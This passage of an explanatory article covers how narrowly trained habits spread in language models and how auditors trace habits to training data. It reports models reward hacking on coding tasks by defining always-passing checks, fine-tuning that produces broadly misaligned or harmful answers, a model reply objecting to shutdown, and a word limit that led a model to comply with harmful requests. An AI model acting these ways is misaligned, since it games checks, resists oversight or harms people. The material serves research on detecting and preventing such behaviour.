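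Habits learned under more distant prompts spread less. (The paper's abstract reverses this relationship.) Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Squaring those figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few extreme prompts may explain part of the result. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to predict which of several prompts will confine a habit better, because it does not predict how far a given habit will spread.

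A side experiment with a harmful behaviour fits the pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice, always with a trigger in the system prompt, and then asked it general questions. When the trigger was a session number, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with the trigger and 48.8% without it. When the trigger described the model as a homunculus born from alchemy, the rates were 67.0% with it and 27.7% without it. A session number doesn't describe the model's character, so on this account it should do little to confine what the model learns to prompts that contain the trigger.

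### Where in the input the habit depends

The researchers also used activation patching to look for the habits inside the models. They ran a trained model on a question and, at one layer, replaced its activations at certain tokens with those of the untrained model on the same input. If goblins appear less often after the swap, the replaced activations were helping to produce them.

They patched the system prompt, together with the marker that opens the user's turn. Separately, they patched the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which is identical in every conversation. In models whose goblin habit had not spread, patching the system prompt removed much of the habit, while patching the reply marker did little. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, whose habit had spread, only patching the reply marker had an effect. Reward hacking showed the same relationship between how far the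 habit spread and which patch worked, although patching the reply marker had the larger effect in most models.

This gives the hypothesis a plausible mechanism. A habit that depends on the reply marker instead of the system prompt can appear in any conversation, because changing the prompt doesn't remove it. But no single layer accounts for a whole habit. In one model, patching the reply marker at the most revealing layer reduced reward hacking only from 72% to 46%.

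### Changing how far a habit spreads

Some other property of the prompts could cause the differences between them, so Zhao and colleagues also tried to change the spread directly. In one experiment, they trained a model in two stages, first with no system prompt and then under a different prompt. When both stages taught the goblin habit, narrowness after the second stage was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 with the second stage alone.

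That fall looks dramatic, but much of it comes directly from the first stage, as the rates show:

| Training | Goblins under the second-stage prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first stage alone put goblins in 46.4% of responses under other prompts. Adding the second stage raised that rate by 21.6 points, to 68.0%, whereas the second stage alone left it at 0.4%. Earlier training under the default prompt therefore made later training spread further, though by less than the headline figures suggest. The effect also appeared when the two stages taught different things. Sycophancy had a narrowness of 20.7 points when trained alone and 7.4 points after a first stage of goblin training.

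A second experiment taught no target behaviour in the first stage. The researchers trained the model to respond to web text under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt just as it would with no system prompt. This cut the distance between the two conditions from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When the model then learned to reward hack under the Nerdy line, the habit spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 points to about zero. The narrowness of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so something besides distance from the default must help to confine it. Perhaps goblins suit a prompt that asks for a playful mentor, but the experiment doesn't test this.

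### A penalty that protects the default persona

If habits spread by changing the default persona, a developer might stop them from spreading by keeping that persona unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' method, persona-preserving regularisation, adds a penalty during training when the model's responses with no system prompt become less like the original model's. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

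In supervised training, the method had the effect the hypothesis predicts. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to mention goblins under a helpful-assistant prompt, mentioned them in 6.1% of responses under other prompts with the method, compared with 50.5% without it. Under the training prompt, the rate hardly changed, at 64.0%.

The researchers then tested it in reinforcement learning, on coding problems with a loophole. The model could define its own checking function, and an empty one that always passed earned as much reward as a correct solution. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained all but one version under a prompt that described the model as an expert Python programmer. For the version with permission to cheat, the training prompt instead pointed out the loophole and allowed its use.

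| Training method | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, prompt that forbids it | Accuracy, programmer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| KL penalty under the training prompt | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| Permission to cheat during training | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% |

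Ordinary training produced hacking rates of 42% to 55% across the four test prompts, and the new penalty kept them at or below 0.2%. A more common penalty, on changes under the training prompt itself, also stopped the hacking but prevented much of the useful learning. Inoculation prompting tries to stop cheating from carrying over to normal use by telling the model during training that cheating is allowed, but it helped only somewhat in this case.

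The result is impressive but doesn't quite match the hypothesis. A method that confines a habit should leave the hacking in place under the training prompt, as it left the goblins. Instead, the hacking disappeared there too. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can reward a trick only after the model has stumbled on it, and that the penalty made this happen less often. That would be welcome when the habit is cheating, but a developer who wanted a playful personality under one prompt might find that the penalty suppressed some of the playfulness there too.

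### Does this explain the Nerdy goblins?

One of the training prompts in the experiments was the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, and the goblin habit learned under it stayed narrow, at 61.9 points. At OpenAI, most goblin mentions also stayed with the Nerdy personality, though some appeared outside it.

The rest of the disagreement comes partly from how the researchers measure spread. Narrowness is a difference in percentage points, so it is a poor measure of changes in how often a rare word appears. In the previous section's invented example, the share of responses mentioning goblins triples, from 1% to 3% with the Nerdy personality and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Narrowness rises from 0.99 to 2.97 points, which makes the habit look more local even though it has also tripled elsewhere. At a rate of 0.03%, an experiment with 1,000 test questions would probably not produce a single goblin,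 though ChatGPT's users would see a great many. An auditor interested in small amounts of spread should therefore compare ratios as well as differences.

GPT-5.5 is harder to explain, because it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 without ever having the Nerdy personality. The two-stage experiment suggests a possible explanation. If the examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised training data lacked the Nerdy prompt, training on them would have taught the default persona to mention goblins directly, as the first stage did. OpenAI has not said which system prompts those examples had.

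The evidence also comes from models far smaller than ChatGPT's, with 4 and 8 billion weights. Nearly all of it comes from supervised training in which every example meant to teach the habit mentioned a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only tended to favour responses that mentioned one. The only reinforcement learning experiment involved cheating on coding tasks. The researchers also did not test contexts that build up over a long conversation, where some users saw goblins mentioned.

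### How a word can grow without being the point of the reward

The Persona Hierarchy Model describes where a habit spreads once training has strengthened it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that strengthen a habit in the first place. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want it to give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. They report verifying it across reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

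A separate group at Cambridge, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how a trait changes in a training step. It turned out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

- s is the amount of the trait in a response. For a verbal tic, it can be 1 if the response contains the word and 0 if it doesn't.
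- ω is the probability of that response after the training step, divided by its probability before.
- Cov(ω, s) is the covariance of the two. It is positive if responses with the trait gained more probability than the others did.
- Δs is the change in the score of one and the same response over the step, and E is an average over the responses of the model before the step.

For a word, the last term is zero, because a text that contains "goblin" still contains it after training. The covariance therefore accounts for the whole change in the goblin rate. The reward doesn't appear in the equation, so a trait can become more common even if the reward never targeted it, as long as it tends to occur in responses that training makes more likely. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

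Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a reward favours playful responses and is indifferent to goblins, but playful responses mention goblins more often:

| Type of response | Share before the step | ω | Share after the step | Share that mention a goblin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful | 20% | 1.20 | 24% | 8% |
| Plain | 80% | 0.95 | 76% | 0.5% |

Before the step, goblins appear in 20% × 8% + 80% × 0.5% = 2.0% of responses. Afterwards, they appear in 24% × 8% + 76% × 0.5% = 2.3%. The difference, 0.3 percentage points, is the covariance. If the ratio of playful to plain responses kept growing by the same factor at each step, the goblin rate would reach about 5.9% after ten steps. It could not pass 8%, because that is the rate among playful responses and nothing in this example raises it.

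Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. In different runs the hint was correct between 10% and 90% of the time. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed its answers. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured directly.

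The match was almost certain because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms. The experiment showed that a moderate number of sampled responses is enough to estimate those terms. The example also differs from the goblins in an important way, because following hints that are usually right is a good way to earn the reward, whereas adding a goblin to an explanation of a printer fault doesn't make the explanation more playful if the joke was already there.

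The equation applies to responses under any prompt, including prompts that training never used. But it doesn't predict ω for those responses, so an auditor needs something like the Persona Hierarchy Model to predict whether a habit will spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

The variety of the training may matter too. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to end up reasoning about how to get reward, even if it rarely did so at first. If this happens because such reasoning earns reward in many environments, a habit rewarded under one prompt should be less likely to become common than one that many rewards favour slightly. The overfamiliar tone that ChatGPT's users first complained about may be a habit that many rewards slightly favoured.

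### What an auditor could check

The Persona Hierarchy Model lets a developer with several personality prompts predict, before training, which ones will leak habits most. The developer can measure how far each prompt is from the default and expect the most leakage from the closest ones. Planting the same harmless word under each prompt in a small copy of the model would show whether this ranking holds. After training, the developer can also test the theory by patching activations. If mentions of goblins in a model like GPT-5.5 come from the default persona, restoring the old activations at the reply marker should make them rarer, and retiring a personality should not be enough to remove them. Only OpenAI can run this test on GPT-5.5, but outsiders can run it on any open model that has a habit of its own.

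The Price equation can divide the growth in a single word's use between types of response, though counting goblins at each checkpoint is an easier way to find the overall rate. This division bears on whether the Nerdy reward favoured goblins themselves or playfulness in general, which OpenAI's published comparison left open. An auditor with the checkpoints could sort responses by how playful they are and count goblins among equally playful ones. If that rate stays level while the total rises, as in the invented example, goblins spread because playful responses became more common. If it climbs, training favoured the word itself or something more closely associated with it than playfulness is.

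## How do influence methods trace a habit to training examples?

Counting mentions of goblins at each checkpoint shows when the habit grew, but not which training examples caused it. Auditors use training data attribution to look for those examples. For each example, they ask how the model would behave if that example had been left out of training.

The direct way to test whether an example caused a habit is to retrain the model without it. This may be feasible for one suspected example, but testing every example in an SFT dataset of 64,000 would require 64,000 training runs, which would take more than seven years at an hour each. The results would also be noisy. Two runs on the same data in a different order produce slightly different models, and removing one example will often change the model less than reordering the data does.

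Influence functions estimate how strongly a training example affects a model's behavior, using the trained model and without retraining it. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how strongly a single observation affects an estimate, and researchers began applying them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation below follows *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which extended the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

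### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts the example z. Now give one example, z_m, a little extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/N) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε × L(z_m, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, while −1/N removes the example by cancelling its share of the average. The aim is to find how θ changes as ε moves away from 0.

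At a minimum, the gradient (the slope with respect to every weight) is zero. Writing J for the average loss, this means:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε × ∇L(z_m, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ)

That is the effect on the weights. An auditor cares about some measured behaviour f(θ), such as how probable a word is, and the chain rule converts one into the other:

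influence of z_m on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ)

The parts have the following meanings:

- ∇L(z_m, θ) is the gradient of the example's loss. It points in the direction that makes the model predict the example worse. Training on the example pushes the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movement in directions where the whole dataset holds the weights firmly in place, and enlarges it where they can move at little cost.
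- ∇f(θ) is the direction in which the measured behaviour increases fastest. The influence is large if the example pushes the weights in that direction.

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would increase the behaviour. Multiplying the influence by −1/N predicts the effect of removing the example.

### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 0, 0, 0 and 4 with the loss ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 1. We treat θ itself as the model's behaviour and ask how much it would change if we fitted the model without the 4.

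- The gradient of the loss on the 4 is θ − 4 = −3.
- The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H⁻¹ = 1.
- Because f is θ, its gradient is 1.
- The influence is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3.
- The predicted effect of removal is 3 × (−1/4) = −0.75.

The mean of 0, 0 and 0 is 0, so the true change is −1. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the size because it uses the curvature of the loss with the 4 still included. Removing the 4 lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.75, and dividing −0.75 by 0.75 gives the correct change, −1.

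With N data points, the formula in this example predicts a fraction (N − 1)/N of the true change, so the error would be only 0.1% with 1,000 points. The error grows if an auditor removes many points at once, as in a realistic retraining test.

### What goes wrong in a neural network

The derivation assumes that there is one best setting of the weights and that training has reached it, but neither is true of a language model. Very different settings can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Researchers get around this with damping, which means adding a small constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal. This penalises large changes to the weights.

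Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this matters. They trained several image-recognition networks on handwritten digits and removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For each removal, they compared the predicted change in the network's loss on test images with the measured change. The table gives the correlations.

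| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Retraining from the finished network | Restricted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals give only rough correlations, but the predictions were clearly of little use for real retraining. They closely matched what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, they start from the trained network and push it away from one example while penalising changes to its other predictions and its weights. They conclude that influence functions give accurate answers "to a different question". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents this reformulation as a response to the poor performance of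 the original.

Answering this different question is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled images. It helps less in finding out where the goblins came from, because that depends on what happened during training. Grosse and colleagues also checked their estimates against the restricted update, and they leave open how well that update captures the training effects researchers want to understand.

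### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. The Hessian of a whole model is too large to store, let alone invert.

Grosse and colleagues approximated the curvature with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. In the example above, the two tables have about 34 million entries in total. EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction, using gradients sampled from the model. The researchers also saved work by multiplying ∇f by the inverse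 curvature once and then comparing the result with each training example's gradient.

One of their tests examined a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal talks with its crew before a spacecraft departs. Larger models thus seem to connect examples by theme as well as by wording, so searching the training data for similar wording would be a less reliable way to find the source of a habit.

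The study also found that influence was spread over many texts instead of a handful, so an auditor should not expect to trace a quirk to a single document. A text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. If quirks follow this pattern, a story that mentions a goblin and later a printer would contribute little to a model's habit of explaining printer faults with goblins. The study covered only a fraction of the pretraining data and no fine-tuning data, but many quirks appear or grow during fine-tuning.

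Some methods need less computation because they drop the Hessian and compare the directions in which a training example and the unwanted reply would push the weights. LESS, published in 2024, is a well-known example. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), it adjusts each training gradient as Adam, a common optimiser, would during training. It also compresses the gradients with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between them. For the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, this reduces each gradient from 25 gigabytes to 32 kilobytes.

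LESS scores an example by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two gradients but not on their magnitudes. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and short responses tend to have larger gradients. A method that takes the dot product of the raw gradients can therefore rank short examples highest, whatever they contain.

Li and colleagues went further and replaced the gradients of the weights with those of the model's internal activations. Their method, RepT (representation gradient tracing), works in four steps:

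1. Choose a layer, preferably one where the activations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Record the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read.
3. Record the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which shows how they would have to change to start that response.
4. Join the two into one signature and rank training examples by how similar their signatures are to that of the unwanted reply.

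When the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, scoring took 20 hours with the classical influence function, 34 minutes with LESS and 22 minutes with RepT. When they trained all 7 billion weights, LESS took 140 hours and RepT took 26 minutes.

RepT's signature suits habits that appear at the start of a response. A model that agrees to a harmful request often begins with a telltale phrase, whereas a model with a goblin habit tends to mention goblins several sentences into an explanation of something else. RepT can also compare every token of two responses, and in one test this identified the exact wrong word a model had learned. But an auditor would make this comparison only after using the signature to find the right example.

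### Turning a quirk into a number

Every method so far needs a measured behaviour f that changes smoothly as the weights change. The share of sampled responses that mention a goblin doesn't change smoothly, because each response either mentions one or doesn't. Auditors therefore use a substitute that does, and their choice of substitute affects which training examples rank highest.

Suppose ChatGPT has explained that "a goblin is hiding in the paper tray". An influence method could measure how training examples affect the log-probability of "goblin" given everything before it, or the average log-probability of all the tokens in the reply. If "goblin" is one token in a 60-token reply, its log-probability has only a sixtieth of the weight in that average.

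This can reverse a ranking, as in the following example, which again uses invented numbers. Training on a dry printer manual raises the log-probability of each of the other 59 tokens by 0.01 and doesn't change that of "goblin". Training on a recipe that contains a goblin joke raises the log-probability of "goblin" by 0.30 and doesn't change the rest.

| Training example | Effect on "goblin" | Effect on the average over the reply |
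|---|---|---|
| Printer manual | 0 | 59 × 0.01 ÷ 60 = 0.0098 |
| Recipe with a goblin joke | 0.30 | 0.30 ÷ 60 = 0.0050 |

The printer manual is nearly twice as influential as the recipe when an auditor measures influence on the whole reply, even though the manual has nothing to do with the habit. Measuring influence on the single word "goblin" fixes this, but it may favour fantasy stories, where goblins belong. An auditor could instead measure influence on the log-probability of "goblin" minus that of a plain alternative such as "fault", averaged over many replies about ordinary subjects.

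None of these measures would detect the raccoons and pigeons that OpenAI later found. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to target a whole category. They find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, then use the strength of the activations along that direction as f. The rest of the formula stays the same.

One demonstration used a model fine-tuned on objectionable opinions. When asked how to get revenge, the model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity verification and privacy. The ordinary influence function, applied to that reply, pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the target was instead a direction for "evil", the top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from the objectionable half of the training data.

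Kowal and colleagues also show that simpler methods approximate theirs. Without the Hessian and the details of how the weights affect the activations, the formula measures how much further along the concept direction the training response lies than the response the model would have given anyway. Leaving out the model's own response reduces the formula further to a probe score. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the preparation of the inverse Hessian.

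| Method | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | The training response's position along the concept direction | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | The same, minus the position of the model's own response | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the concept, using gradients and the Hessian | 1,170 seconds |
| Influence function | Effect on one reply, using gradients and the Hessian | 1,161 seconds |

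The vector filter gives a high score to an example full of goblins even if the model would have written the same thing without training on it. The projection difference corrects for this with a modest amount of extra compute. The interpretability company Goodfire has used related methods to search preference data, as the next section describes.

### Can the methods find examples that researchers planted?

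The easiest way to test attribution is to mix a few unusual examples into ordinary data, train a model on the mixture and see whether a method ranks those examples first. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), by the team that later developed RepT, reports this test with 20 harmful examples and a growing number of harmless ones. The table shows how often a harmful example ranked first in the tests on Llama 2. DataInf and LiSSA are two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian.

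| Share of harmful examples | Gradients without the Hessian | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

Picking at random would have succeeded 8% of the time in the last row, so two of the influence methods did far worse than chance. Random error alone would not explain that, so something must have pushed harmless examples to the top. One plausible cause is that short responses tend to have large gradients. Comparing the model's activations on the training example with those on the unwanted reply worked almost every time.

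It worked less well for finding all the harmful examples. At the 8% share, the top 20 included only about half of them for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral-7B. An auditor needs only one good example to illustrate the cause of a habit, but needs to find nearly all of them to remove that cause.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions failed. First, damping can outweigh the curvature information, which would explain why methods with and without a Hessian often gave similar results. Second, it is unclear when a fine-tuned model has converged. Third, changes in weights don't track changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, yet harmful fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests by 91 percentage points and harmless fine-tuning raised it by 0.2. The third reason is weaker than the others because influence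 functions also account for the direction in which the weights move. The study also didn't test EK-FAC.

RepT did much better on a similar task, with 250 harmful examples among 5,000. For Llama 2, 99.6% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 5.6% for the classical influence function. The size of the gap between RepT and LESS is uncertain, because the same paper's comparison of running times lists LESS at 85.1% on what appears to be the same test. In a second task, the researchers put the token "TY" before some prompts and changed the sentiment of their responses. RepT found those examples almost perfectly, while LESS did little better than chance.

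Near-perfect scores partly reflect how distinctive the planted examples are. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, makes the task harder in a realistic way by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones and adding safe look-alikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. Each method receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above all the others.

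With Llama 3.1 8B, the score for activation similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585 when the look-alikes were included, and the score for LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, scored 0.827 without them and 0.817 with them. The attribution methods had matched on the style and subject of the unsafe examples as well as the harm. In a search for the training examples behind the goblins, the look-alikes would be playful explanations that don't mention goblins.

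A dedicated classifier or a text search often works better than attribution when the auditor already knows what the responsible examples look like. Attribution should be more useful when the cause and the effect share few words. Jiao and colleagues tested this by planting false facts and changing key names, such as replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the supporting examples no longer matched by wording. With Llama 3.2 1B, a standard word-matching search put 24% of the relevant examples in its top 50. LESS found 57%, and a plain comparison of gradient directions found 58%. Comparing activations found 55%, so most of the gain came from using the model's internals, and gradients added little beyond activations.

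No method was best on every task. When Jiao and colleagues used LESS to choose fine-tuning data for three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the resulting model did no better on any of them than models trained on randomly chosen data.

### Does changing the examples change the behaviour?

Finding planted examples is a test of retrieval. The claim behind attribution is causal, and checking it requires retraining.

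Kowal and colleagues ran such a check on four datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half contained either bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken arithmetic or objectionable opinions. Training on any of these can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B again. Its score for "evil" answers fell substantially, and Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training only on the top-ranked examples raised the score. The full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while a small selected part of it produced a score roughly ten times as high. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where wrong sums don't resemble evil answers.

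These are favourable conditions, since half of each dataset was bad by design and the researchers knew that half caused the behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked under conditions closer to an ordinary audit. They studied abstention, the habit of declining to answer questions that have no answer, in four open models trained on a realistic SFT dataset. For f they used the average log-probability of suitable replies to 300 unanswerable questions. They then ranked the whole dataset with EK-FAC and selected 1,600 examples (2.5% of the dataset) from each end.

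The researchers retrained the models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and rewriting the responses. According to the formula, deleting the top-ranked examples should make a model abstain less, and doubling their weight should make it abstain more. Neither had a reliable effect. The effects varied between models, were often no larger than those from making the same change to random examples, and sometimes went in the opposite direction to the prediction. Stronger or weaker reweighting didn't help.

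Rewriting the selected responses so that they declined to answer worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions afterward.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
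| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The ranking contained information, because rewriting the selected examples changed the models more than rewriting random ones did. The models also declined somewhat more questions that they should have answered. Another experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results. On the HarmBench test, the unmodified OLMo2-7B scored 0.841 for safety. Deleting the highest-ranked examples and deleting the lowest-ranked ones both gave 0.825, although they should have had opposite effects. Rewriting the responses in the highest-ranked examples to comply with requests lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. On a set of jailbreak prompts, however, the corresponding scores were almost equal, at 0.334 and 0.346.

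Luo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that influence functions find examples with a real effect on a behaviour. A developer could use this to repair a quirk such as a verbal tic by rewriting the top-ranked examples without it, which should do less damage than deleting them. The result is less encouraging for an audit, because a rewritten response is new training data, and its effect does not show that the original response caused the quirk. Deleting examples comes closer to testing that, but the ranking was not reliable for deletion.

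Deleting the top-ranked examples may not remove the habit, even if the ranking is right. If thousands of other examples teach the habit more weakly, the model can still learn it from those. The base model may also have had the habit already. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried many standard attribution methods on several broad habits of an OLMo model, including bold formatting and telling users "your feelings are valid". Removing the suspected examples often had very little effect. The cause may even be invisible in the text of the examples, as a later section discusses.

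The evidence therefore supports using attribution to list training examples that may have caused a habit. A high score is a reason to read an example and to run a retraining test on the group it belongs to. Testing the group is more important than testing the single example, because a habit as small as a favourite word could come from thousands of examples that each have a slight effect, and removing only the top few would leave most of them in place.

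### Why reinforcement learning is harder

The experiments above concern pretraining and SFT, where the model learns from a fixed dataset. The formula also fits preference training with DPO, if each pair of responses is treated as one training example. It fits reinforcement learning badly, but OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to a reinforcement learning reward.

One difficulty is that the model writes its own training data. Deleting a rollout from early in training would change the model slightly, and the changed model would then write different rollouts for the rest of the run. The influence formula holds all the other examples fixed, so it leaves out this effect, which could be the main one for a habit that reinforces itself.

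The text of a rollout also doesn't reveal which way it pushed the model. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each rollout changes the weights in proportion to:

(its score − the average score for the task) × ∇ log-probability of the rollout

In the earlier printer example, the two rollouts with a gremlin score 0.80 and the six without score 0.70, so the average is 0.725. Each gremlin rollout gets a factor of +0.075, and each of the others gets −0.025. Training therefore makes the gremlin rollouts more likely. If the scores had been swapped, the same two gremlin rollouts would have made gremlins rarer. An auditor therefore needs the scores as well as the rollouts, and a developer may not have kept both.

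Deleting examples would miss the cause in any case. If the auditor removes one gremlin rollout, the other still gets its bonus, and so will the next one the model writes. The auditor would need to consider a different reward instead. In the example, giving all eight rollouts 0.70 would make every factor zero, so training on them would not reinforce the gremlins. OpenAI examined the reward in this way by comparing scores for rollouts with and without creature words, but did not estimate how much each rollout contributed.

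Influence functions could still help the auditor study the reward model, because it learns from a fixed set of human or machine preferences. The behaviour f would be the reward model's score for a response with "goblin" minus its score for the same response with "fault" instead. Ranking the comparisons by influence would then suggest which ones had taught the reward model to favour "goblin". If the scores came from a language model that followed written grading instructions, the auditor would do better to change the instructions and score the same rollouts again.

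## What has been found by searching open preference data?

OpenAI could explain its models' mentions of goblins because it had the rollouts and their scores. Outsiders can do similar work on the Olmo models because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its training recipes, data and checkpoints. They can see what changed between two checkpoints, read the preference pairs that may have caused the change, remove them and retrain. "The Olmo pipeline is end-to-end reproducible," said Leon Bergen of the interpretability company Goodfire in Ai2's (2026) account of the company's work.

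Goodfire has searched this data in two studies. In the first, its researchers traced a harmful behaviour they had already noticed. In the second, they tried to predict what a dataset would teach a model before training on it. They also tested their repairs on planted mentions of goblins and on problems already in the data. Goodfire is building the second study's methods into a commercial product, so it has a financial interest in the results.

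### A word limit that weakened refusals

OLMo 2 7B refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the same request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the model complied in 95 of 100 attempts. The checkpoint from just before DPO refused every time, with or without the word limit, so the weakness came from preference training. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri investigated this weakness in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026).

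They had first seen the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They took 120 harmful requests from it that came with an instruction about length, tone or format, and sampled 100 responses to each. Harmful responses became much more common from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, but only when the formatting instruction was present. The effect was stronger in the version with 32 billion weights. The behaviour is too harmful to call a quirk, but it can be used to test attribution on a cause that nobody planted.

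### Matching the behaviour to training pairs

Gradient methods estimate how a training example moves a model's weights. Xiao and Aranguri compared activations instead, in four steps:

1. They collected prompts that brought out the change. Another model, Grok 4, wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers attached formatting instructions. They kept the 150 requests that produced a harmful response only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the instruction.
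2. For each of these prompts, they ran both checkpoints' responses through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the activations for each response. Subtracting the SFT response's average from the DPO response's average gave a behaviour vector. The mean of the 150 behaviour vectors was their probe.
3. They did the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected response's average from the accepted one's. This gave a datapoint vector.
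4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the datapoint vector d and the probe b.

score = (b · d) ÷ (|b| × |d|)

An invented example with two dimensions shows how the score works, though real activations have thousands. The first dimension represents compliance with harmful requests, and the second represents response length. If DPO made responses much more compliant and slightly longer, the probe might be (3, 1).

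| Training pair | Datapoint vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted response complies, rejected one refuses | (2, 0) | 0.95 |
| Accepted response refuses, rejected one complies | (−2, 0) | −0.95 |
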